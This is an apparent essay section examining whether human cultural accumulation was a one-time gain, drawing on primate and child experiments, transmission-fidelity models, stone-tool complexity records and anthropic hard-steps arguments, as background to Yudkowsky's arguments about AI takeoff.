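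A blog post, *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), unfairly accuses Yudkowsky of ignoring cultural evolution, which his paper discusses at some length. Yudkowsky concedes that better brains may have contributed less than the moon landing suggests, since humans are also far more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate far better. Any credit we give to population size or writing reduces the credit due to better brains.

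### Comparing children with apes

In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests were about the physical world, such as finding a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger or choosing the right tool. Others were social, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze. Children and chimpanzees both averaged 68% on the physical tests, and orangutans 59%. On the social tests, children averaged 74%, chimpanzees 36% and orangutans 33%.

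These scores suggest that young children are ahead of apes mainly in learning from others. However, humans ran the tests and gave the demonstrations, so only the children were learning from their own species. Human adults reason about the physical world far better than chimpanzees do. That later advantage could come from years of learning from others or from a brain that takes longer to mature, and a test of toddlers can't separate the two.

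Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, tested whether groups could build on an earlier solution. Their puzzle box had three stages, each with a better reward than the last. Pushing a door aside gave access to the first reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to the second, and turning a dial let it slide further still to the third. The rewards were carrot, apple and grapes for chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys, and increasingly attractive stickers for children aged three and four.

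| Group | Individuals | Time with the box | Stopped at stage 2 | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 35 | 2.5 hours | 4 | 15 |
| Chimpanzees | 33 | 30 hours | 4 | 1 |
| Capuchins | 22 in one year, 18 in the next | 53 hours | 2 | 0 |

In four more groups of chimpanzees, the researchers trained one female to complete all three stages, but this did not help the others much. The animals' failure was not simply due to greedy companions, since chimpanzees that lost more food to scroungers did better and dominant ones did not keep the box to themselves.

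The children worked on the box together. Dean and colleagues counted 23 times when one child told another what to do, and 215 times when a child gave away a sticker. The researchers saw no teaching among the animals, and no animal voluntarily gave away its food. All 15 children who reached stage 3 had received instruction or stickers from another child, or had mostly copied what others did. Of the eight who solved nothing, seven had no such support.

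Dean and colleagues did not test children alone with the box. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues did so in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* (2020) and found that children could reach the final stage without help. Dean and colleagues' experiment therefore does not show culture exceeding what an individual could invent. Reindl and colleagues argue that it fits only a looser definition of cumulative culture, based on the process of building on earlier steps. Their result also suggests that children had an advantage as individual problem solvers, which favours Yudkowsky's view.

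The use of stickers as rewards may also have mattered. In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, the primatologist Victoria Horner wondered whether the children would have been so easy-going if they had been working for candy.

### Learning a skill that nobody in the group invented

Some researchers think apes never copy a technique they could not have invented. On this view, seeing others feed may draw an ape to the right place or object, but the ape then works out the technique for itself. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring and drop the ball in.

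No chimpanzee managed this in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each group, and within two months 14 others had learned the skill. Each had been close by for at least nine successful demonstrations. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that an average-aged, middle-ranking female who had seen ten demonstrations would learn at least 5.6 times as fast as one who had seen none. But learning was unreliable, and one chimpanzee was present for 406 demonstrations without succeeding.

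Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, found something similar in an insect with a brain smaller than a grain of rice. To open a box containing sugar solution, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, and then push a red tab. No bee in three colonies without a demonstrator opened the box, even though one colony had access for 72 hours over 24 days. Of 15 bees that foraged alongside a trained demonstrator, five learned to open it.

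All five successful bees had demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one movement. By following close behind, these bees may have learned to connect the first push with the reward, which would not require an ability to imitate. Van Leeuwen and colleagues likewise leave open whether their chimpanzees copied the technique or only learned which objects and places mattered.

The ability to learn what one could not invent therefore probably does not distinguish humans from other animals. But neither experiment tested whether an animal could improve the skill and pass the improvement on. The chimpanzees' success also may not extend to harder skills. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn* reports that four chimpanzees from the same sanctuary failed to learn to make and use sharp stone tools in six social learning conditions.

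### How copying errors add up

About 22% of the untrained chimpanzees and a third of the observing bees learned the skill they were shown. The accuracy of such learning, called transmission fidelity, matters because a culture can build only on skills that last long enough for someone to improve them.

Suppose everyone who knows a skill shows it to one other person, who learns it with probability *p*. Counting the inventor, the expected number of people who ever know the skill is:

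**1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *p*)**

If a skill passes from person to person with 90% accuracy, the chain averages 10 people, and at 95% it averages 20. Halving the error rate doubles both how long a skill lasts and the number of people who might improve it. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a blog post about how quickly AI might advance, uses this example to explain how a small cognitive change could suddenly make culture much more useful.

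The result changes if each person has two learners instead of one. Someone who knows the skill then passes it to 2*p* people on average. The skill always dies out eventually if this number is below one, and may last indefinitely if it is above one. Let *q* be the chance that a skill known by one person dies out. This happens if both learners either fail to learn it or learn it but have lines that die out later, so *q* = (1 − *p* + *pq*)². For *p* above one half, this gives *q* = ((1 − *p*)/*p*)².

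| Accuracy *p* | One learner each: expected number who ever know the skill | Two learners each: chance the skill lasts indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1.8 | 0 |
| 55% | 2.2 | 33% |
| 90% | 10 | 98.8% |
| 95% | 20 | 99.7% |

When each teacher has two learners, raising copying accuracy past 50% is the important improvement, and going from 90% to 95% makes almost no difference. More accurate copying can therefore have rising or sharply diminishing returns, depending on how many people learn from each teacher.

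The biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, used a simulation to study the effect of losing skills. The simulated population starts with two simple skills. At each of 5,000 steps, it invents another simple skill, combines two existing ones, modifies one or loses one. Lewis and Laland used the rate of loss to represent fidelity, because skills that learners copy badly disappear sooner.

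Culture accumulated only when losses of skills made up no more than half of all events, and it became much richer when losses fell from 50% to 40% of events. The loss rate alone accounted for 75% of the variation in how rich a culture became, compared with 30% for the rate of combining skills. The rate of inventing entirely new skills had no detectable effect.

A threshold near one half is unsurprising, since a population gains and loses skills equally often at that point. But loss was the most important factor even when Lewis and Laland varied the four rates independently. A more serious limitation was that they had no measurements of how accurately different species copy, so nobody could say how close chimpanzees were to the threshold.

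### Language and chains of learners

Researchers can study how culture builds up by arranging people in chains, with each person learning from the one before. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews experiments in which people passed on designs for paper aeroplanes, hand-axes and baskets. Improvements were more likely to accumulate when participants could teach or talk, and when groups were larger or partly connected with each other.

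In one such experiment, published in 2015, Thomas Morgan and colleagues had 184 adults learn to strike sharp flakes from stone. Some could only examine finished flakes, some could also watch a toolmaker, and others received teaching with or without speech. Watching was little better than examining the flakes, but teaching helped, and spoken teaching helped most.

This makes language a good candidate for the change that let human culture take off. A speaker can explain which details matter and warn of mistakes that someone who only watches might never see. Ekström, Gärdenfors and colleagues (2025), in *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins*, point out that the low position of the human larynx makes choking more likely, so it must have brought a benefit that outweighed this risk. That benefit seems to have been speech. Apes have some of the abilities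 that speech needs, and two chimpanzees learned to say "mama", but no ape can produce the full range of human vowels.

Truskanov and Prat argue in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world* that exact copying can fail to preserve a skill when conditions vary, and that learners who correct themselves by trial and error may pass on skills more reliably. For example, a cook who copies a teacher's every movement but has a hotter oven will burn the bread, while one who knows how the bread should turn out can adjust. If they are right, faithful transmission depends partly on how well individuals solve problems.

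Experiments with children also suggest that cultural accumulation takes more than a willingness to copy. Adults in transmission chains readily improve on what they inherit, according to *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information*. But Reindl and Tennie (2018), in *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, found that chains of young children building towers did not accumulate improvements. Children already outdo apes at social learning, so something that develops later must also matter. It could be better reasoning, or it could be skill or knowledge that adults got from culture.

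Other chain experiments favour Henrich's view. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reports that technology can improve even when participants don't understand why it works, provided they copy the more successful versions. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues had chains of five people adjust weights on a wheel to make it roll faster down a track. Later participants got the wheel to roll faster than earlier ones did, but understood the physics no better. A group's best technology can therefore be a poor guide to how well its members think.

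### How culture could make brains grow

Culture might also be one reason hominin brains grew. According to the cultural brain hypothesis, brains evolved to store and manage useful knowledge, whether individuals discover it or learn it from others. Once a group knows more than one member can remember, individuals with larger brains can learn more of what the group knows. They can then help the group accumulate more knowledge, which makes even larger brains worthwhile.

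Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues simulated this process in 50 groups over 200,000 generations. In their model, a larger brain raises the risk of death, while knowledge lowers it and can increase the number of offspring. Brain size limits how much an individual can know. They called a culture cumulative if a member with an average-sized brain had less than a 0.1% chance of acquiring the group's average knowledge alone.

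Such cultures evolved only under narrow conditions. In simulations that began with individuals who learned only on their own, copying had to be almost perfect. If social learning was already widespread, copying accuracy above about 85% was enough under a wide range of conditions. Knowledge also had to improve survival substantially, and a take-off was less likely if a few individuals had most of the offspring.

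A take-off also required individuals to be moderately good at discovering things alone. Those who were too good at it gained little by copying, while too few discoveries left little worth copying and kept brains smaller. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that human culture began with ancestors about as innovative as chimpanzees.

If the hypothesis is right, selection for larger brains strengthened as culture grew, as Yudkowsky assumes in the careful version of his argument. Culture could also have raised the fitness returns to larger brains while the cognitive returns fell. An extra 100 cm³ of brain might have been nearly useless to an *Australopithecus* with little to learn, but valuable to a later hominin surrounded by skilled toolmakers.

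The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. Among simulated species that relied mainly on social learning, the correlation between brain size and group size was 0.72, compared with the 0.48 to 0.61 that Muthukrishna and colleagues cite for real primates. The correlation between brain size and the length of the juvenile period was only 0.17 in the simulation, compared with 0.61 in primates, though the two measures of the juvenile period differ. These are again only correlations, and the model assumes that larger brains hold more knowledge.

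Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, produced the same feedback in a separate simulation. The feedback was more likely when some learned behaviours benefited the individual and others benefited the group.

### Whether the gain can be repeated

The one-time-gain argument holds that much of the human advantage over chimpanzees came from crossing a threshold, when hominins began to accumulate knowledge. This gain happens only once, so a mind with a larger brain or better algorithms than ours would not gain as much over us as we gained over chimpanzees.

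A related version of the argument is that a mind that reaches the human level can perhaps understand anything, so further improvement brings little. Humans understand concepts that chimpanzees apparently can't represent at all, such as the number thirty-seven. Yudkowsky considers this version much weaker, because many people try to learn linear algebra and fail, so human minds evidently have room for improvement.

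His first reply to the argument from culture is that culture needs minds able to use it. He expects chimpanzees would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years, even if engineers could transfer skills from one chimpanzee's brain to another's. In the tricks example, the human total is 2 × 1,000. Without the ability to keep knowledge, only two tricks would remain, but halving inventiveness would also halve the total. When two causes multiply like this, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

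The children who solved Dean's box alone and those who failed to improve on each other's towers give this reply some support. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) also supports it, by comparing the conditions that favour accurate and inaccurate copying. In its model, inaccurate copying can evolve when individual learning is demanding and rare, while accurate copying needs conditions that are harder to meet. This could explain why many animals learn from each other but few, if any, accumulate much culture. Other results count against the reply. Herrmann's toddlers did no better than chimpanzees on physical problems, and the wheels in Derex's experiment improved without participants understanding them better.

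*Continuing the takeoffs debate* offers three possible reasons why chimpanzees lack advanced cultural skills, with a rough probability that each is the most important:

- The skills are not much use without better general or social abilities (40%).
- Selection did not directly favour them (45%).
- They are too complex for a chimpanzee-like mind to evolve (15%).

The second reason, which draws on an argument by Paul Christiano, is that natural selection may not favor a simple change that would make culture possible, because passing on knowledge may help a group enormously while barely helping the individual who does it. If that happened, the sudden rise of humans is weak evidence about the returns on improving minds in general. If either of the other reasons is right, earlier improvements in individual minds helped make culture possible, so some of culture's benefits were returns on those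 improvements.

Yudkowsky's second reply is that humans may be barely past the threshold, because people pass on knowledge slowly and lose much of it when they die. He imagines thousands of copies of Einstein who could transfer complete skills to one another, as AIs might. Compared with them, humans could be 1% of the way past the threshold rather than 99%.

But the first 1% of knowledge sharing might add more than the rest. Yudkowsky concedes that a thousand individuals who share a little knowledge might outperform a hundred million who share none, while a hundred million who share a little might still outperform a thousand who share perfectly. In the table for two learners, too, the largest gain comes just past 50% and later improvements add little.

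Against this, he asks why the gains after the printing press seem larger than those from speech or writing. If speech had already brought most of the benefit, better ways of spreading knowledge should have added little. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* describes a long series of such improvements, including explicit teaching and the compulsory schooling that followed the Industrial Revolution.

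The threshold may also return as skills become more complex. Suppose a skill has 20 steps, a learner has to get every one right, and each skilled person teaches two learners. At 95% accuracy per step, a learner succeeds 36% of the time, so each skilled person leaves fewer than one successor on average and the skill dies out. At 97%, a learner succeeds 54% of the time, and the skill can last. A 40-step skill would still die out at 97% but could last at 98.5%. Each improvement in accuracy then allows more complex skills to last, even though it hardly affects simple ones.

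Yudkowsky argues more broadly that every improvement is a one-time gain, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice. He accepts that hominins crossed important thresholds, but doubts that such a young species has already crossed all of them. Experiments on apes, bees or children cannot show how many remain. A large threshold ahead would not mean that returns are steady, because progress could be slow until a mind reached it and then very fast.

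## What stone tools show about the timing of cultural growth

If hominins crossed a threshold when they began to accumulate knowledge, their tools should show roughly when that happened. Apart from bones, chipped stone is the only evidence that covers the whole three million years of brain growth. The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are 3.3 million years old (Key 2026, *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*).

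### Counting the steps in making a tool

A toolmaker strikes flakes off a block of stone, called the core. Archaeologists can reconstruct the method from the scars on the core and the waste flakes around it. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, Paige and Perreault (2024) used such reconstructions to count the steps in toolmaking, such as turning the core between blows or heating the stone so that it flakes more easily.

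They compared these counts with a baseline for what hominins could achieve without cumulative culture, based on the tools of other primates, the efforts of inexperienced people and an experiment in random flaking. In that experiment, reported in *Experimental Insights into the Cognitive Significance of Early Stone Tools*, Moore and Perston (2016) chose at random where to strike next. Some of the results still looked like handaxes or carefully prepared cores.

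*The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige 2022), an earlier thesis on the same question, counts up to five steps in the random sequences. Some chimpanzees use six steps to make and maintain a brush-tipped stick for catching termites. That figure combines the methods of a whole group, and young chimpanzees take years to master the technique, perhaps partly by watching others. The baseline may therefore be higher than one individual could invent alone.

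Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that making stone tools took one to six steps until 1.8 million years ago, four to seven from then until 600,000 years ago, and five to 18 since. Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins depended on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago. The thesis had dated the crossing of the chimpanzee baseline to 1.8 million years ago, when one method reached seven steps. The 1.2-million-year gap between these dates seems to depend on whether one step more than chimpanzees is enough to indicate cumulative culture.

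The date of the speed-up is also uncertain because old sites are rare. Only 12 of the 56 toolmaking sequences in the thesis are more than 770,000 years old. A larger sample is more likely to include an unusually complex tool, so the highest complexity found would tend to rise towards the present even if toolmaking had stayed the same. Before correcting for this, Paige estimated that the speed-up came between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago. After Paige thinned out the recent sites and allowed for errors in dating and counting, the range covered almost the entire 3.3 million years, though dates within the past million years remained the most likely.

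Sample size has much less effect on the median, which doubled from five steps before 770,000 years ago to ten between then and the end of the Ice Age. Stone toolmaking therefore very probably became more complex, but perhaps not suddenly.

### Measures that rise at different times

Step counts give holding the core in one hand the same weight as pressing off tiny flakes with a pointed tool. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* instead measures how deeply actions nest inside one another, as when a toolmaker prepares an edge in order to remove a flake that will thin the tool. Making Acheulean handaxes involves deeper nesting than the simpler flaking of the older Oldowan tradition.

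Ben‐Dor and Barkai compare several other measures:

| Measure | How it changed |
|---|---|
| Cutting edge per unit of stone | rose sharply from the Oldowan to the Middle Palaeolithic, which began about 300,000 years ago, then levelled off |
| Steps in toolmaking | nearly flat until about 600,000 years ago, then rose |
| Size of blades | shrank from several hundred thousand years ago until after the Ice Age |
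| Greatest distance that people carried stone | rose about a hundredfold, to several hundred kilometres by the coldest part of the last Ice Age |

Archaeologists also count the parts in a finished tool. A handaxe has one part, while a stone-tipped spear has a point, a shaft and something to hold them together. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* dates the first such composite tools to between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. Very small blades are useful only as parts of larger tools, so the shrinking blades also reflect the shift to composite tools.

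Ben-Dor and Barkai conclude that no single measure tracks progress across the whole record, because toolmakers improved different things at different times. Someone who measured only cutting edge would conclude that progress had stalled during a period when toolmakers were making tools with more parts. The data on the distances stone traveled are the weakest, because they are maximum values from six studies in different regions and stone can travel a long way by trade.

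None of these measures covers most of what hominins made from wood, hide and fibre. The oldest wooden spears, digging sticks and structures date to at least 400,000 years ago, according to Key, but wood that old survives only in rare conditions, such as waterlogged ground. The six-step termite stick would rot away, so an archaeologist who found only the stones that chimpanzees use to crack nuts would count two steps. Early hominins could likewise have had wooden tools more complex than their stone ones.

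### How the dates compare with brain growth

The table shows the tools alongside Gingerich's four phases and the period since the Ice Age. The step counts in the last two rows come from Paige's thesis, which treats those two periods separately.

| Years ago | Brain size | Steps | Other developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 to 2.0 million | level | 1 to 6 | simple flakes |
| 2.0 to 1.5 million | grew | 1 to 6, then 4 to 7 | first handaxes (1.76 million), regular use of bone tools (1.5 million) |
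| 1.5 to 0.7 million | level | 4 to 7 | barbed bone points (800,000), controlled fire (780,000) |
| 700,000 to 10,000 | grew | 5 to 15 | wooden spears, composite tools |
| last 10,000 | shrank by 7 to 11% | 6 to 19 | farming, metal, writing, computers |

The second phase of brain growth began about 700,000 years ago, and the number of steps used to make stone tools began to rise about 600,000 years ago. These dates match well, since the gap between them is no larger than the usual error in dating a skull.

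During the first phase, brain size roughly doubled, but the longest toolmaking sequence grew only from six steps to seven. Handaxes appeared in the middle of this phase, probably made by *Homo erectus*, so step counts may miss a real advance. But the evidence that handaxes required more complex planning comes mainly from refined later ones, which Emory University (2021) dates to about 500,000 years ago. Random flaking can produce the shapes of the earliest handaxes.

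One good match is weak evidence of a connection, because any two rising series will coincide somewhere. If the connection is real, larger brains may have led to better tools, or better tools may have brought in the food that larger brains needed. Toolmaking also depends on hands. Key points out that preparing the edge of a core before striking it, a technique from about 500,000 years ago, takes more force than any earlier way of handling a core. The timing of this technique may therefore reflect stronger hands rather than cleverer brains.

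The largest mismatch is in the last 10,000 years, when technology advanced enormously while brains shrank slightly. Stone tools show little of this advance. The longest toolmaking sequence rose from 15 steps to 19, and the greatest variety of stone technologies at one site was 16 kinds, one fewer than the peak of 17 about 200,000 years ago.

### Whether population size explains the tools

Technology might have advanced because more people were learning from one another. The best-known case for this view is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. According to Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items when Europeans arrived, while Aboriginal people on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians had once made bone tools, but these became rarer from 8,000 years ago and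 then disappeared.

Henrich explains the losses with a model in which *N* people all try to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short by an amount *α*, but results vary, and *β* measures how much. In a large group, a few lucky learners surpass their teacher, and the next generation copies them. The average skill then changes by:

**change per generation = −*α* + *β* × (0.577 + ln *N*)**

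A skill improves if it has more than e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577) learners and decays if it has fewer. The ratio *α*/*β* measures how hard the skill is to pass on.

| Difficulty (*α*/*β*) | Learners needed |
|---|---|
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 learners for a typical skill. With that many, a skill of difficulty 7 would survive, while one of difficulty 8 would slowly decay. The decay doesn't require anyone to become less intelligent, and Henrich assumes that cognitive ability is the same in all human populations.

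The returns to population in this model diminish steeply, since each further unit of difficulty takes 2.7 times as many learners. *Greater than the sum of its parts* instead models people combining existing inventions into new ones, and in that model a small increase in population can produce a disproportionately large increase in the number of inventions.

*Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* (Powell, Shennan and Thomas, 2009) extended Henrich's model to 100 groups that exchange members. In the model, skills accumulated more when groups lived closer together or people moved further. The researchers then used genetic estimates of past population density to predict when art, ornaments and more advanced tools would appear. Their threshold was the density of Europe 45,000 years ago, when these became common there.

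| Region | Predicted date (years ago) | Archaeological date (years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 101,000 | about 90,000 |
| Southern Asia | 52,000 | about 30,000 |
| Northern and central Asia | 40,000 | about 22,000 |

The prediction for Africa is good and the other two are poor. Even the good prediction is weak evidence, because the estimate of Europe's effective population (roughly, its number of breeding adults) ranges from 280 to 15,934.

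Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both models. They point out that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that population size has no effect if everyone does so. Henrich had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that if people sometimes copy their parents and sometimes the best expert, skills change more slowly but the number of learners needed stays the same. Vaesen and colleagues also argue that a shrinking population could keep a difficult skill by practising more. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population had a much smaller effect when they defined complexity by how far the parts of a technology depend on one another.

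Studies of recent societies disagree about whether larger populations develop more complex tools. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that among 40 farming and herding groups, those with larger populations had more varied and complex toolkits. But better tools can also feed more people, so the larger populations may be a result of the better tools. Among hunter-gatherers, who are a closer match for early humans, *Expanding the causal menu* reports that risk, such as the danger of food running out, predicts complexity better than population density does. It also quotes a review in which more than two-thirds of tests did not support the population hypothesis.

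The environment alone doesn't easily explain Tasmania, however. The people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar or harsher climate and had bows, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. Population size probably matters in some circumstances, but its effect doesn't follow a general law that would let us subtract it from the archaeological record.

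### Whether tools can measure individual intelligence

Complex technology can disappear without any known change in the brain. In southern Africa, art, ornaments and advanced tools appeared by about 75,000 years ago, largely vanished by 60,000 years ago and later returned. *The Acheulean handaxe* points out that a brain improvement about 100,000 years ago could explain why they appeared but not why they vanished.

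Stone tools can also be a poor guide to the rest of a society's technology. While Tasmanians were losing their bone tools, their stone tools became smaller and finer, so an archaeologist who had only the stone tools would have thought their technology was improving.

A simple tool shows only the minimum intelligence its maker must have had. People today can make Oldowan flakes, and so could hominins with brains a third the size of ours. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap in the African Oldowan record long enough to suggest that hominins ever forgot how to make stone tools. They may have taught the skill reliably for a million years, or it may have been easy enough to reinvent whenever a group lost it.

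Complex tools have the opposite problem, because they depend on what many people contributed and passed on. If each skilled person teaches two learners, as in the previous section, a five-step skill can survive an error rate of up to 13% per step, and a ten-step skill up to about 7%. Roughly halving the error rate would therefore be enough to explain the doubling in the median number of steps. Speech, more patient teaching or a longer childhood could have reduced errors that much without making anyone a better inventor.

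Tools are therefore a poor measure of individual intelligence, and the rise in step counts can't establish that cognitive ability kept pace or accelerated, as line 2 of Yudkowsky's argument requires. Tools are more useful for comparing groups that lived at the same time. Neanderthal toolmaking had a median of 10.5 steps and that of Ice Age *Homo sapiens* had a median of 10, so the stone tools are no evidence that our own species was more intelligent.

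## Whether our own existence biases the evidence

All the skulls and tools described so far come from a planet where intelligence evolved, and we could not have found ourselves on any other kind. Whether intelligence evolves on almost every planet with life or on only one in a trillion, its inhabitants will look back on a history that led to them. Our existence therefore can't show that intelligence was easy to evolve. This distortion of the evidence is called an observation selection effect.

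In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, the physicist Brandon Carter (1983) describes a barn that is losing wheat. Someone who wants to know whether mice or rats are to blame sets a trap and catches a mouse. If the trap is too small for rats, catching a mouse is no evidence that rats aren't to blame.

If observers exist only where evolution was lucky, a hard step and a far harder one could appear to take about the same time. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's argument that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* can't have been much harder than the one before, because it did not take much longer.

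### Why very hard locks take no longer than hard ones

The economist Robin Hanson explained this in 1998 with an example that *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes at length. People try to open five locks by guessing combinations at random. The easiest lock takes 0.01 hours on average, and each of the others takes ten times as long as the one before. Everyone has one hour, and we hear only from those who open all five.

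| Lock | Average time with no limit (hours) | Average time among those who succeed (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.24 |

The successful lockpickers also have 0.24 hours left over on average. An observer could tell from their times which locks were easy, but not that the fifth lock was ten times harder than the fourth.

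Yudkowsky gives a simpler version with two locks. Lock A takes between 0 and 200 hours, with every time in that range equally likely, and lock B takes between 0 and 20 hours. A lockpicker has two hours for both. The chance that A takes any particular tenth of an hour is 1 in 2,000, and for B it is 1 in 200. We can then compare two ways of succeeding:

- A takes 1.2 to 1.3 hours and B takes 0.4 to 0.5 hours: 1/2,000 × 1/200 = 1/400,000
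- A takes 0.4 to 0.5 hours and B takes 1.2 to 1.3 hours: 1/2,000 × 1/200 = 1/400,000

Lock A is ten times harder than lock B, but a successful lockpicker is as likely to have spent longer on B as on A. Those who succeed spend an average of 40 minutes on each lock and have an average of 40 minutes left over. The difficulty of the locks affects only the share of people who succeed, here 1 in 2,000. If A took up to two million hours, 1 in 20 million would succeed, and they would still average 40 minutes on each lock.

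In evolution, a hard step is one whose average wait is longer than the time a planet stays habitable. If such a step has a small, constant chance of happening each year, and it does happen while the planet is habitable, it is almost equally likely to happen at any point in that time. Hanson's *New Hard Steps Results* reports that the statistician David Aldous extended this result to histories that can branch along many paths.

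### How many hard steps Earth's history allows

Carter used a similar model to explain a coincidence. Life on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation, and the Sun will burn steadily for about 10 billion in total. Carter saw no reason why evolution should typically take about as long as a star lasts, so he expected it to take either much less time or much more. If it typically took much less, we should have arrived much earlier. He concluded that it typically takes far longer, and that Earth was one of the rare planets to pass at least one hard step in time.

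The model also limits the number of hard steps, because having many of them would push success towards the end of the available time. If *T* is the time available and *n* the number of hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish by time *t* is:

**share = (*t* / *T*)^*n***

With Carter's figures, *t*/*T* is 0.4. The share is 40% for one hard step, 16% for two and 6% for three, so he settled on one or two. More recent estimates give Earth only about another billion years before the Sun makes it uninhabitable, which raises *t*/*T* to about 0.8. The share is then 21% for seven hard steps, as Shulman and Bostrom report, and about one in five billion for a hundred.

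Our existence could hide how difficult a handful of evolutionary steps were, but not hundreds of them. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that observation selection effects can't have sped up the evolution of intelligence uniformly over the past few billion years.

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) surveyed the hard steps that researchers have proposed. The most popular were the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. They are about 840 million years apart on average, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. This roughly even spacing fits the model but only weakly supports it, because some researchers had used even spacing to choose candidates.

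### Whether the human lineage includes a hard step

With five hard steps in 5.5 billion years, each should take about 900 million years on average. Yudkowsky therefore argues that the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is too short for a hard step. If the wait for a hard step began with the first *Australopithecus afarensis*, the chance in this model that it would end within the 3.4 million years before the oldest known *Homo sapiens* is only about 0.3%. Yudkowsky describes a hard step in the 50 million years or so since our ancestors were about as intelligent as mice as improbable but not quite impossible, which fits the model's 4.5% chance for that period.

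The weak point is the assumption about when the wait began. A hard step becomes possible once everything it depends on is in place, which may have been long before *Australopithecus*. Suppose language needs a very unlikely change in the brain, one that could have happened in many kinds of intelligent animal. Most planets might then have such animals for a billion years without any of them evolving language. On a planet where the change happened, a civilisation might follow within a few million years, and its archaeologists would find a rapid rise much like ours.

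The model allows for a recent hard step, because observers should appear soon after the last hard step if only easy ones remain. Carter himself suggested that "the final breakthrough in cerebral development" might be a hard step, and the origin of *Homo sapiens* is on every list that Mills and colleagues surveyed. On their list of five, the step before it is the origin of animals, so the wait for *Homo sapiens* lasted over half a billion years.

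Shulman and Bostrom draw a more cautious conclusion than Yudkowsky. They infer that at most one hard step has happened in the roughly six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If there were five hard steps in total, the chance that the last two came within six million years of each other is about 0.5%. The timing is therefore good evidence against two or more hard steps in the hominin line, but it can't rule out one.

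Evidence from other lineages can narrow down where a hard step might be, because our existence guarantees only that our own ancestors succeeded. Octopuses use tools and have good memories, but their last common ancestor with us was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Elephants and crows also evolved considerable intelligence separately from apes. Shulman and Bostrom take this as evidence that going from the first nervous systems to fairly clever animals was not a hard step. They add that the common ancestor may already have had some rare feature that made this possible, and that an octopus's kind of intelligence might not scale up to ours.

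The same reasoning applies within the hominins. We would probably be here even if brains had grown only in Africa, so their separate growth in Asia and Europe is evidence that larger brains did not require extreme luck. But a lucky change in an ancestor shared by all three populations could have made this growth possible, and luck may have mattered for something we can't see from skulls, such as language.

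### Luck that takes little time

The timing argument works only if the hard steps remain possible for as long as a planet stays habitable. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall extended Carter's model to include catastrophes that undo a step, and found that hard steps can then happen quickly or in clusters.

Suppose a lineage dies out after a million years on average, while its next step would take 100 million years on average. Only about 1% of such lineages would take the step before dying out, and those that succeeded would take about a million years on average. If the step were ten times harder, only about 0.1% would succeed, but they would still take about a million years. So two hominin steps that seem to have taken about the same time could have differed greatly in difficulty.

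Shulman and Bostrom think that plausible rates of catastrophe would not change their limits much. But by catastrophes they mean disasters such as asteroid impacts, and single lineages can die out far more often than such disasters occur. Brains grew separately in three regions, which is better evidence against this kind of luck, at least for brain size.

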